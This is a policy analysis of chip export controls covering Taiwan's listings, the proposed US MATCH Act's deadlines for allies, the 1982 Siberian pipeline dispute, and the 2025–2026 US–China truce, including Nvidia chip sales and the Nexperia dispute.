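Fortune (2025) reported that Taiwanese companies need approval to ship anything to a listed buyer, but according to a summary of the official statement in MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), they need a permit only for controlled items. The official version is more reliable, and it means Taiwan's list is weaker than the American Entity List, which can cover ordinary goods.

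Taiwan's list also omits some companies on the American one. In August 2026 a Taiwan-based researcher recommended that Taiwan review companies the United States had listed before 2022, but advised against automatically copying every American entry, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026).

### Keeping advanced processes out of China

Taiwan controls manufacturing know-how more tightly than it controls chips. In 2022 it created a list of national core technologies that includes methods for making chips at 14 nanometres and below. People who work with these technologies must pass a review before they travel to China. The economics ministry has also limited Taiwanese investment in Chinese chip factories since 2002.

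These rules would matter if a US–China bargain went beyond selling chips. Washington could let TSMC fill Chinese orders from its factories in Taiwan, but it could not promise Beijing an advanced TSMC factory in China. TSMC would need the Taiwanese government's approval for the investment, and it would have to transfer some of Taiwan's most protected technology.

### If Washington lifted its rules

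Taiwan has not generally treated unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report from June. Without the American restrictions, Taiwanese law would therefore leave much of the trade open.

| What China would receive | Taiwanese restriction that would remain |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips for a designer that Taiwan has not listed | Apparently none for ordinary commercial sales |
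| Chips for Huawei or SMIC | A permit if the chip is a controlled item |
| Equipment in the 12 categories restricted for China | A permit |
| Technology for making chips at 14 nm or below | Core-technology protections |
| A Taiwanese-owned advanced chip factory | Investment limits and review |

Huawei is the most uncertain case. The United States could remove the company from the Entity List and let TSMC make its processors again. Taiwan's ability to stop the shipments might then depend on whether it classed those processors as controlled goods. The Taiwanese government could settle that question by adding advanced AI chips to its own list of controlled goods.

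In June 2026, Taiwanese officials were considering controls on AI chip sales to all customers in mainland China as part of trade talks with Washington. They were still considering tighter rules in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Weighs Tougher AI Chip Export Controls on China* (2026). The penalties under discussion include five-year prison terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

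In November, the economics ministry was planning to align Taiwan's regulations with the US foreign direct product rule under a new US–Taiwan trade agreement, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026).

The wording of Taiwan's rules could decide whether it can veto a US decision to relax chip controls. If Taiwan only punishes companies for exporting chips without a required US licence, the US can reopen the trade by dropping the requirement. If Taiwan adds advanced chips to its own control list, exports would still need Taiwanese permits even if a later US president dropped the US requirement. The Trump administration may therefore be making it harder to relax restrictions later by pressing Taiwan to tighten its controls now.

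### What Taipei would gain and lose

Taiwan's chip companies would welcome more Chinese orders, and politicians in Taipei are uneasy about restricting them. Chips have made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth-largest, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). But TSMC may have little room for extra customers during the AI boom. A January 2026 rule on selling certain AI chips to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires that making them not take foundry capacity away from American buyers.

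TSMC might also turn down legal Chinese orders. After the Sophgo investigation, it has good reason to fear that a customer will lie about where its chips are going. It would probably want clear written permission from Washington, and perhaps protection from penalties if a customer deceived it. An agreement could use TSMC's records, since a foundry knows how many chips it has made for each customer.

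The effect on Taiwan's security is harder to judge. Many Taiwanese call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because a war would cut off chips that other countries need. "Maybe somebody will refrain from attacking," TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022. On this view, Taiwan is safer if China keeps buying from TSMC and would lose that supply in a war. Relaxing equipment controls would weaken the shield by helping SMIC replace TSMC. By the same reasoning, Taipei should prefer that the US let TSMC make more chips for Chinese customers than let China buy more machines.

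TSMC's best chips could also help the Chinese military plan or fight a war against Taiwan, which weakens the argument. Chang himself said only "maybe". A Taiwanese government could reasonably support selling modest processors while opposing large shipments of the most capable ones, and it would have particular reason to refuse Huawei.

Taiwan also depends on American weapons and on the possibility that American forces would defend it, so openly resisting a US president is very risky. When Washington wanted tighter controls, Taipei prepared them despite its caution about the industry. It would probably also go along with a decision to loosen them, at least for companies it had not listed itself.

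The talks could worry Taipei more than the chip sales. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would almost certainly refuse to sign an agreement with Taiwan's government, so American and Chinese officials would negotiate without Taiwan over what TSMC, its most important company, could sell. The United States has surprised Taiwan before. In December 1978 it gave Taiwan's president only a few hours' notice before announcing that it would recognise Beijing instead of Taipei.

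Chinese state media already portray Taiwan's cooperation as submission. An expert in Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) accused Taiwan's government of offering the chip industry to Washington as a "certificate of loyalty". If Taiwan passed strict controls at American request and Washington then traded away its own controls, Taiwan's government would have angered Beijing and Taiwanese exporters for nothing, and its opponents would surely say so.

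Washington could reduce these fears by consulting Taipei before the talks and stating publicly that they would not cover Taiwan's political status or American arms sales. It could also offer China access to TSMC only for chips below a set performance level, and exclude Huawei. Taipei might quietly accept that, but it would be much more likely to object if Chinese negotiators could present the access as American recognition that they had a right to bargain over Taiwan's industry.

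## The MATCH Act: a US attempt to compel allied controls

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allied governments a deadline to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment similar to the American ones. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to that country's machines. This would undo much of the 2024 exemption, which generally lets Dutch and Japanese companies sell to China without an American licence. The bill would also limit what a US president could offer Beijing, because it would write into law some controls that the department can now lift on its own.

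Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, lists ten original cosponsors, five from each party. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the companion bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*. Its cosponsors include Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader.

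### How the deadline works

The first House text was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). Later in April Baumgartner proposed a rewritten version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). This substitute gives the main tasks to the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security and the secretary of state, who must coordinate with the energy and defence departments. The process has four steps:

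1. **Review.** Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the officials identify the "key chokepoint" equipment and the key Chinese factories that warrant controls.
2. **Negotiation.** They immediately start asking allies to require licences for key equipment going anywhere in China, and for almost anything containing a chip that goes to a key factory. The allies would normally have to refuse these licences. They would also have to require licences for servicing machines in key factories.
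3. **Deadline.** After 240 days, the officials either certify that every allied supplier has adopted these controls, or others "having the same practical effect", or send Congress a list of those that have not. Commerce can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.
4. **Extension of US controls.** Unless the officials can certify all the allies, Commerce must apply US controls to exports from the countries on the list.

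If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027 to comply, or until 27 October with the extension.

The bill lets Commerce extend its controls either by removing the existing exemption and claiming authority over the finished machine, or by restricting the American components inside it. The second method may be harder to resist, because even if a Dutch court rejected an American claim over a Dutch scanner, it could not make a supplier in California ship the light source.

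Companies would also have little chance of stopping the new rules in an American court, because the bill applies a provision of the 2018 US export control law that exempts such rules from most ordinary judicial review.

### Which machines and factories it covers

Equipment counts as a key chokepoint if no "country of concern", such as China, makes a comparable product in high volume. In principle, a tool could lose that status once a Chinese company made a comparable one in high volume. But the bill also lists equipment that counts regardless, including any that already needs a licence for China under a presumption of denial.

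The original bill covered all immersion DUV machines, regardless of their overlay accuracy. It also named cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and the tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections through stacks of memory chips. The substitute replaces these names with categories on the US control list. It requires officials to ignore one technical limit for one category of scanner, apparently the limit on overlay. If so, the bill would still cover immersion scanners that the Dutch government has chosen not to control.

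Components can also count as key equipment. The officials must consider light sources, lasers, optics and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place, and must justify leaving any of them out. An "allied supplier country" is any ally that makes key equipment. The bill could cover Germany because the German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners.

The key factories include Chinese plants that make advanced chips, restricted plants belonging to SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, and all Chinese toolmakers. Because the toolmakers are on the list, a Japanese company might need a licence to sell even a fairly ordinary component to Naura.

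Both versions exempt existing factories in China that remain foreign-owned, so the Samsung and SK Hynix plants should qualify. They would still need their annual American licences, and the exemption would not cover new plants.

### How the House committee text differs

| | Original | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the review | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
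| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Decisions on sales to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing in key factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| US controls return if an ally weakens its own | Within 60 days of a finding | Within 60 days of a finding |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

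The substitute gives allies more time, and a presumption of denial leaves officials more room for exceptions than a policy of denial. The original also had the five-year expiry, so it is not a concession.

For ASML, the most important difference between the original bill and the substitute is servicing. Under the original, the United States would have refused licences to maintain machines in key factories, and many of those machines would eventually have stopped working. The substitute requires a licence but contains no direct instruction to refuse it. But officials must certify to Congress each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could mean that American and allied officials must use the same test, or that the presumption of denial applies to servicing too.

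### Its place in the defence bill

Congress rarely passes export control bills on their own. Supporters have therefore tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes.

In June Baumgartner proposed adding the MATCH Act to the House's defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the 240-day deadline and the 60-day extension. Officials would have to consult allies when choosing which equipment and factories to cover, and could certify an ally's compliance to Congress in confidence. Confidential certification could suit Japan, which might prefer to refuse more Chinese orders without announcing a new policy. The House allowed debate on 320 floor amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. It passed the bill in July,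 mostly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted Baumgartner's amendment.

The Senate's version was stuck at the time because Democrats objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. But the MATCH Act was due to go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that senior senators agree on, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office republished. By October the two chambers were reconciling their defence bills, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

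The bill's chances improved in November after new revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, Reiners (2026) argues that the revelations weakened the influence of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had helped persuade the Trump administration to enforce chip controls loosely. Reiners thought the MATCH Act had looked unlikely to pass before the scandal but now looked set to be added to the defence bill.

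On 5 December Congress was still trying to include it and planned a final vote before the holiday recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). This Taiwanese report says allies would have 150 days to comply, which was the original deadline. Either the Senate has kept that deadline or the report is describing the bill as Ricketts introduced it. Negotiators do not appear to have published a final text, so nobody outside the talks can be sure which version allies would face.

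### What it would do to relief

The Commerce Department can now loosen most of its equipment controls by publishing a new rule. If the substitute became law, the department would have to keep controls on all key American equipment and key Chinese factories for five years. A president who had promised Beijing to end them sooner would need Congress to change the law, even if every ally agreed. After five years the department could repeal the controls, but they would not expire automatically.

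Commerce could still relax the controls in practice by licensing selected sales, because a presumption of denial allows exceptions. But it would have to tell Congress each year that it was still applying the presumption, which would be hard to believe if it approved most applications.

| Type of relief | Now | Under the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ending US controls on an American etching tool | Commerce | Congress, if the tool is key equipment |
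| Licensing one such tool | Commerce | Commerce, against a presumption of denial |
| Licensing a Dutch immersion scanner | Dutch trade minister | Dutch trade minister, and Commerce too if the Netherlands had not complied |
| Servicing a Dutch scanner in a key factory | Dutch licences for controlled parts and software | A Dutch or American licence for all servicing, possibly both |

The bill would also discourage allies from loosening their own controls. If the Netherlands missed the deadline and came under US controls, Washington could lift them once the Dutch adopted matching controls. If American officials later found that the Dutch had "materially weakened" those controls, they would have to tell Congress and restore the US controls within 60 days.

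The substitute adds that an ally can weaken its controls through "licensing administration policies or practices". The US controls could therefore return if the Dutch or Japanese government quietly approved more licences for China.

This clause has gaps, though. The 60 days start only when the officials make a finding, and the bill sets no deadline for making one. The president can dismiss both officials. If the president wanted the Netherlands to approve more sales as part of a bargain with China, the officials could decide that nothing important had changed. Read literally, the clause also applies only to an ally whose exports had already come under the extended US controls. An ally that complied before the deadline and relaxed its controls later might escape it.

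Reiners likewise expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply the law, and notes that Trump wants good relations with Chinese President Xi Jinping. Trump might therefore still be able to offer China some relief without Congress. But Beijing would have reason to value that relief less, because a later administration could start enforcing the law.

### The case for the bill

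Supporters argue that current controls treat American companies unfairly, because foreign competitors can fill some orders that American toolmakers must turn down. The bill's statement of purpose calls for a "level global playing field".

Servicing is another gap, since ASML's engineers can often work in Chinese factories without the permission that American engineers need. The bill defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process. Restricting servicing would affect China's current output much sooner than a ban on new machines, which does little about the ones China already has.

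A deadline could also strengthen American negotiators. The United States has been asking allies for tighter controls since 2022, and the allies have had good reason to wait in case Washington changed its mind. Waiting would be riskier if the law required Commerce to act after 240 days. The law would also stop American negotiators from settling for much weaker controls, and make it harder for a president to trade the controls away. Many supporters probably welcome this, since Ricketts considers blocking the equipment essential to hold back China's chip industry.

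The bill's deadline is a weakness because it could give Chinese chipmakers up to 300 days to stockpile equipment. They bought heavily in the months before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect in 2023. If Commerce extends the deadline, it must report what it has done to prevent stockpiling, but it has no such duty during the first 240 days.

### The case against it

Allied governments object first to being told what to do. 葉 reports that the Dutch government calls the bill unacceptable "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of one country's law to conduct in another. Beijing often uses the same phrase about American sanctions. The bill lets allies write their own controls only if these have the same practical effect as the American ones, which would leave allies little say over the policy.

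The economic cost would fall mostly on ASML. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to 葉. ASML could probably absorb the loss while the AI boom lasts, but some of its suppliers might find it harder. China could also retaliate. Reiners notes that when Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 over a dispute with the United States, European companies suffered too. Beijing might well punish the Netherlands to deter other governments from following Washington.

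Opponents also warn that the bill would speed up the replacement of foreign tools with Chinese ones, since Chinese chipmakers could no longer count on repairs to their Dutch machines. Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency before anyone proposed the bill, as supporters can point out, but a factory manager who can still get a reliable Dutch scanner has less reason to test an unproven Chinese one. The bill would probably hurt China most in its first few years and less as Chinese suppliers improved.

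Reiners also argues that European governments do not share the American interest in holding back Chinese AI and may even benefit from having an alternative to the leading US labs. If so, Europe and the US disagree about the purpose of the controls as well as who decides on them, and some European governments might not mind if Washington relaxed its own controls.

### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government declined to comment publicly on the bill in the spring, but by November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was criticising it in parliament.

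Dutch and other European diplomats have lobbied against the bill in Washington, as have members of the Dutch royal family, according to Reiners. The EU trade commissioner has criticised it too, and on 30 November the Dutch won the support of France, Germany and three other EU countries.

French support gives the campaign more influence in Brussels, where the Netherlands could not achieve much alone. That support does not commit France to much yet, since none of these governments has publicly said what it would do if the bill passed.

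The campaign's main difficulty is that the White House has not taken responsibility for the bill. According to 葉, a senior European official said that when the EU raised its concerns, American officials replied that the bill was an initiative of Congress. The Dutch government therefore has to persuade members of Congress instead of reaching a private understanding with the president, and many of those members want to limit the president's freedom to compromise on China.

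### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States tried to impose its export controls on European companies during the Cold War, and the attempt lasted less than five months. In the early 1980s, Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. President Ronald Reagan opposed the project because it would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Europe more dependent on Soviet gas. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, Reagan banned American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

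European companies could still supply the pipeline, so on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. Some had already signed contracts, including manufacturers building General Electric-designed turbines.

Their governments told them to deliver anyway. France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from complying with the American ban. In September a court in The Hague ruled that Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another American company, had to honour a contract for seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The judge found that international law gave the United States no right to regulate the sale.

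Washington punished several companies by cutting them off from American oil and gas equipment and technology, but the shipments continued. On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions and said the allies had agreed to study East–West trade and strengthen their joint controls. The French government immediately denied joining any such agreement. The pipeline was finished, and Siberian gas reached France in early 1984.

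### Why it might go differently now

The pipeline dispute shows that European governments can defeat American extraterritorial controls when they want the trade badly enough and their companies can deliver without American help. ASML is much less able to do so. A turbine maker could finish its order with designs and parts it already had, but ASML makes light sources in California and needs a continuing supply of American parts for its scanners. The Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes DUV light sources, but the bill directs officials to consider controlling light sources, so Japan might come under the same pressure.

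ASML also has much more to lose in the United States than in China. Its customers include Intel and Micron, and most of its other big customers rely on American tools and software. It would probably obey an American order even if the Dutch government objected. When Trump restored US sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU tried to protect trade with Iran by using its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Many large European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers.

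The Dutch government might also be unwilling to go as far as France and Britain did. Those governments had supported the pipeline from the start, whereas the Netherlands already blocks sales of EUV machines to China and requires licences for most immersion scanners. It could hardly order ASML to deliver a machine it considered dangerous. It would have a better case for defying Washington over routine servicing or the older machines it has left uncontrolled.

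Recent experience suggests that pressure can work when an ally gets something in return. For example, the Dutch government put the 1970i and 1980i scanners on its own control list and got the licensing decision back from Washington. The MATCH Act offers a similar exchange, because an ally that adopts equivalent controls can keep its companies out of the American licensing system. Even a government that resented the offer might accept it to avoid American licensing.

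The United States would also find it harder to retreat than it did in 1982. Reagan could end the pipeline sanctions with an announcement, but Congress would have to amend or repeal the MATCH Act. That makes the threat more credible but makes compromise harder once the controls take effect. Continued US grain sales to the Soviet Union also weakened Reagan's position, and Europeans could make the same complaint today about Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China.

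Washington could therefore probably stop most sales of new ASML machines even if the Dutch government objected. It would be harder to get the government's willing cooperation, which the controls need for inspections, customs checks and information about Chinese buyers. The Dutch authorities could formally comply with an agreement but put little effort into enforcing it.

### Whether compulsion could also loosen controls

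If Washington claims authority over a Dutch scanner, the scanner needs an American licence as well as a Dutch one, and Washington can refuse the American licence. It has no equivalent way to remove the Dutch requirement.

The usual threats also work poorly for getting allies to relax controls. If Commerce threatened to block ASML's sales to China unless the Netherlands approved more of them, a Dutch government that wanted to refuse would lose nothing by ignoring the threat. Washington could threaten to withhold parts that ASML needs for its other customers, but withholding them would also delay machines for chip factories in the United States. Threats to impose tariffs or reduce military cooperation could be powerful, but the United States could make them without the MATCH Act.

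The Act might even leave Washington with less power to relax controls. To satisfy it, allies would add more equipment to their own control lists and tighten licensing, and those measures would not expire with the American law. A president who wanted to reopen trade with China in 2032 might have to ask the Netherlands and Japan to abandon controls that Washington had forced them to adopt. They might gladly drop the ones they had never believed in, such as limits on servicing older machines. But by then their ministers might have defended the rest in parliament as necessary for national security, and they would have to explain why that was no longer true.

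## The 2025–2026 trade truce: US concessions and the allied response

While members of Congress were trying to tighten controls on China, the Trump administration was trading some away. In 2025 it let Nvidia sell China an AI processor that it had restricted a few months earlier and, as part of a truce in the trade war, suspended a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. It later approved sales of a much better processor. None of these steps needed an allied licence, but they gave allied governments reason to wonder why their own companies were still turning down Chinese orders.

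### Nvidia's H20 and H200

In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier American limits. The same month, China started licensing exports of several rare earths, a group of metals that carmakers and chip factories need. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but it soon weakened. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, Beijing objected to new American guidance on Huawei's chips, while Washington added export controls on jet engines, ethane and chip design software because China was still restricting rare earths.

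American officials gave different accounts of what they were prepared to trade. On 9 June, during talks in London, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the United States would lift controls on certain chips if China approved rare earth exports (Export Compliance Daily, *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls*, 2025). Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a senator that the administration had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20 (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). In July the administration lifted that restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to Chinese exports of rare earth magnets and argued that the H20 was by then only Nvidia's fourth-best chip (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

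In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 too, this time for a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 was at least a generation ahead of China's best chips, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025). After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the administration cleared H200 sales to several Chinese companies, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*.

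Allied governments had nothing to approve because US export law treats these processors as American products, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan and much of their memory comes from South Korea. So we cannot read the allies' silence as agreement, and we can infer even less from it about whether they would license their own chipmaking machines.

### What the sales did to the American argument

The United States had persuaded its allies partly by accepting losses first. Dutch and Japanese officials were reluctant to join the controls in 2022, according to The Wire China, so the United States imposed them alone that October. Alan Estevez, then the Commerce official overseeing export controls, called this a "down payment" that showed the United States had "skin in the game". By the end of January 2023, after separate meetings in Washington with Biden's national security adviser, both allies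 had agreed to follow.

Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing AI for military use, but was also clearly following the United States. He summed up the government's reasoning as "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States". If he is right, the H20 decision weakened the second reason for Japan's controls, because Washington seemed less likely to object to sales to China, but left the military reason unchanged.

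Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) made a similar point about the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. American governments had spent years persuading them to give up sales and risk Chinese anger on security grounds. The think tank argued that Washington would struggle to make such requests again if it would waive its own security concerns for a share of the revenue. Some policymakers also worried privately that Washington would next use tariffs to push companies such as ASML to move production to the United States.

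Two fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis drew different lessons from the deal. Christopher Cytera thought China would develop the chips anyway, so the United States might as well collect some money in the meantime. Elly Rostoum thought the Dutch government and ASML would take the deal to mean that they were on their own. Rostoum asked why Europeans should forgo sales of lithography machines if Washington was selling exemptions from its own rules, and expected the deal to encourage them to negotiate directly with Beijing.

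This is a good argument about fairness, but it treats chips and the machines that make them as much the same. A Chinese company that buys an H200 must return to Nvidia for a better one, while a factory that buys a scanner can use it for years to make chips that replace Nvidia's. Matthew Eitel, the Center's chief of staff, described the administration as reasoning that selling older American chips would keep China dependent on American technology. By that reasoning, Washington should keep blocking the machines while it sells the chips, and a Dutch minister who accepted it could keep blocking the machines too. Jack Galloway, also writing for the Center, expected ASML to benefit from a more open Chinese market but doubted that Trump would drop the restrictions on EUV.

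Rostoum's argument is more persuasive for older scanners and for servicing, where the security benefit is smaller because China already has the machines, and where a Dutch company bears the cost while Nvidia gets its exemption. Democrats in Congress also worried about the allies. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, complained in a letter to Lutnick that the administration had relaxed controls on chip design software "for nothing in return" and antagonised the partners it needed for controls on equipment. The Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected to bargaining with chip controls at all, since the law authorises them for national security and foreign policy.

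### No visible loosening by the allies

No ally appears to have publicly relaxed its equipment controls because of the H20 or H200 decisions, and some tightened theirs. The EU added the more accurate immersion scanners to its own control list in November 2025, and Taiwan added more chipmaking equipment to its list in February 2026.

These measures took a long time to prepare, so they are weak evidence of how allies reacted. EU member states had accepted the new controls in May 2025, two months before the H20 reversal. Stronger evidence is that the Dutch government left its scanner controls unchanged throughout 2026, even though it had had plenty of time to respond and was angry with Washington about the MATCH Act. Japan had a separate reason to keep its controls after its dispute with Beijing over Taiwan began in November 2025.

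Governments could have approved more licences without announcing it. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reports that in April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to begin shipping some of its DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn. But ASML has long sold China older DUV machines that are on no control list, so the planned shipments do not show that Dutch policy had changed. ASML also expected China's share of its sales to fall in 2026, which would be surprising if the Dutch ministry had begun approving many more licences.

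### Nexperia: a Dutch company in a US–China truce

The 2025 truce directly involved one allied company, Nexperia, which is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. The United States put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, when a listing did not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries.

The Commerce Department's new affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any company owned 50 percent or more by listed firms. This would have made it much harder for Nexperia to buy American goods and technology. The rule appeared on 29 September 2025, according to Dutch economics minister Vincent Karremans's answers to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris* (2025).

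On 30 September Karremans used the rarely invoked Goods Availability Act to give the Dutch state power to block decisions by Nexperia that would harm the company. He said its Chinese chief executive had been moving production, money and technology to a factory the executive personally owned. The order did not take over the company or stop its normal production.

On 1 October Nexperia's other directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles corporate disputes, to investigate. The court suspended the chief executive.

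On 4 October China began requiring an export licence for every Nexperia product leaving the country. Karremans corrected the many newspapers that called this a ban, but agreed that the economic damage would be large if China refused or delayed the licences. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). European car factories risked running out of very cheap chips that they could not quickly replace.

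Trump and Xi then agreed to their truce in South Korea at the end of October. Fortune (2025) reported that China would suspend its newest export restrictions for a year, while the United States would pause some tariffs and drop a planned 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bloomberg's *US to Announce Nexperia Chip Shipments From China to Resume* (2025) reported that the White House was also preparing to announce that Nexperia would resume shipments from China. On 10 November the Commerce Department suspended the affiliates rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. By then, some Nexperia chips were reportedly moving again.

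| Measure | Who could lift it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Commerce Department | It suspended the rule in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese export licences for Nexperia products | Chinese government | Shipments began to resume in November 2025 |
| Dutch ministerial order | Dutch economics minister | He suspended it on 19 November 2025 |
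| Restrictions on Wingtech's control of Nexperia | Dutch courts | Still in force, and the Enterprise Chamber added more in November 2026 |

### How far Washington consulted The Hague

The Dutch government had discussed the affiliates rule with the US government well before intervening at Nexperia. Karremans told parliament that the talks were mainly about the harm the rule might do to the company. He said the United States had played no part in his decision to issue the order, and he declined to describe any other contacts about export controls or sanctions.

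Court documents from October 2025 suggest there was more American pressure than this implies. They record US officials telling the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to win an exemption from the rule. The Dutch government therefore knew what Washington wanted, though this does not contradict Karremans, who gave the executive's conduct as his reason and said he received specific evidence of it only in September.

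It is less clear what the US government told the Dutch about its talks with China. The Dutch government was holding its own negotiations with China, with support from the European Commission, and Dutch officials travelled there in the week that Karremans suspended his order. Yet news that the shipments would resume came from Washington, in connection with a deal between Trump and Xi. There seems to be no public record of whether American negotiators asked for Dutch agreement first. They may have kept the ministry informed, or presented it with a finished arrangement that it was happy to accept.

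The Dutch had little reason to object to the 2025 deal, which restored a supply of chips that Europe badly needed and suspended an American rule that the Dutch government had complained about. Its easy reception is a poor guide to how the Dutch would respond to an agreement that called for them to license scanners for China, because they would have to give something up.

The American deal also left the Dutch order in place. The Dutch minister chose to suspend it seven weeks after issuing it, once chip exports had begun to recover. Chinese pressure probably influenced him at least as much as American diplomacy, because Beijing could stop the exports again. If Beijing wanted the Netherlands to approve equipment sales, it could try the same kind of pressure without going through Washington.

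### Nexperia after the truce

The company stayed divided after the order was suspended, because the court's restrictions on Wingtech remained. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its Chinese operations, and Wingtech blamed this for a loss of 406 million yuan (about $60 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). The Chinese unit had started looking for other wafer suppliers in late 2025. By September 2026 it had rebuilt much of its supply chain inside China, Yicai Global reports.

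Wingtech and Nexperia continued their dispute in court. Wingtech sued for 8 billion yuan in China, where a court froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about €274 million, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

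Court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to break up the company, while Wingtech says the officials proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations from the rest.

A Dutch export licence for ASML is simpler than the Nexperia case because the trade minister can issue it without a court. But Nexperia still shows the risk of relying on a few sentences in a US–China agreement to govern a company in a third country. A year after the White House prepared to announce that Nexperia's shipments would resume, the company's European and Chinese halves were working largely against each other.

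### Whether anyone bargained over equipment

There appears to be no public report that the United States offered to relax controls on chipmaking equipment in the 2025 or 2026 talks, or that China specifically asked it to. The two governments may have discussed this privately, but their known offers and requests concern other matters.

In London in June 2025, the administration was ready to remove recent restrictions on chip design software, jet engine parts, chemicals and nuclear materials, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Voices Optimism as China Talks Stretch to Day Two*. In Madrid that September, Chinese negotiators wanted the United States to ease security restrictions on Chinese investment and cut tariffs on materials for Chinese-built factories in the US, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg's *China Urges Trump to Lift Security Curbs in Push for Deals*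 (2025).

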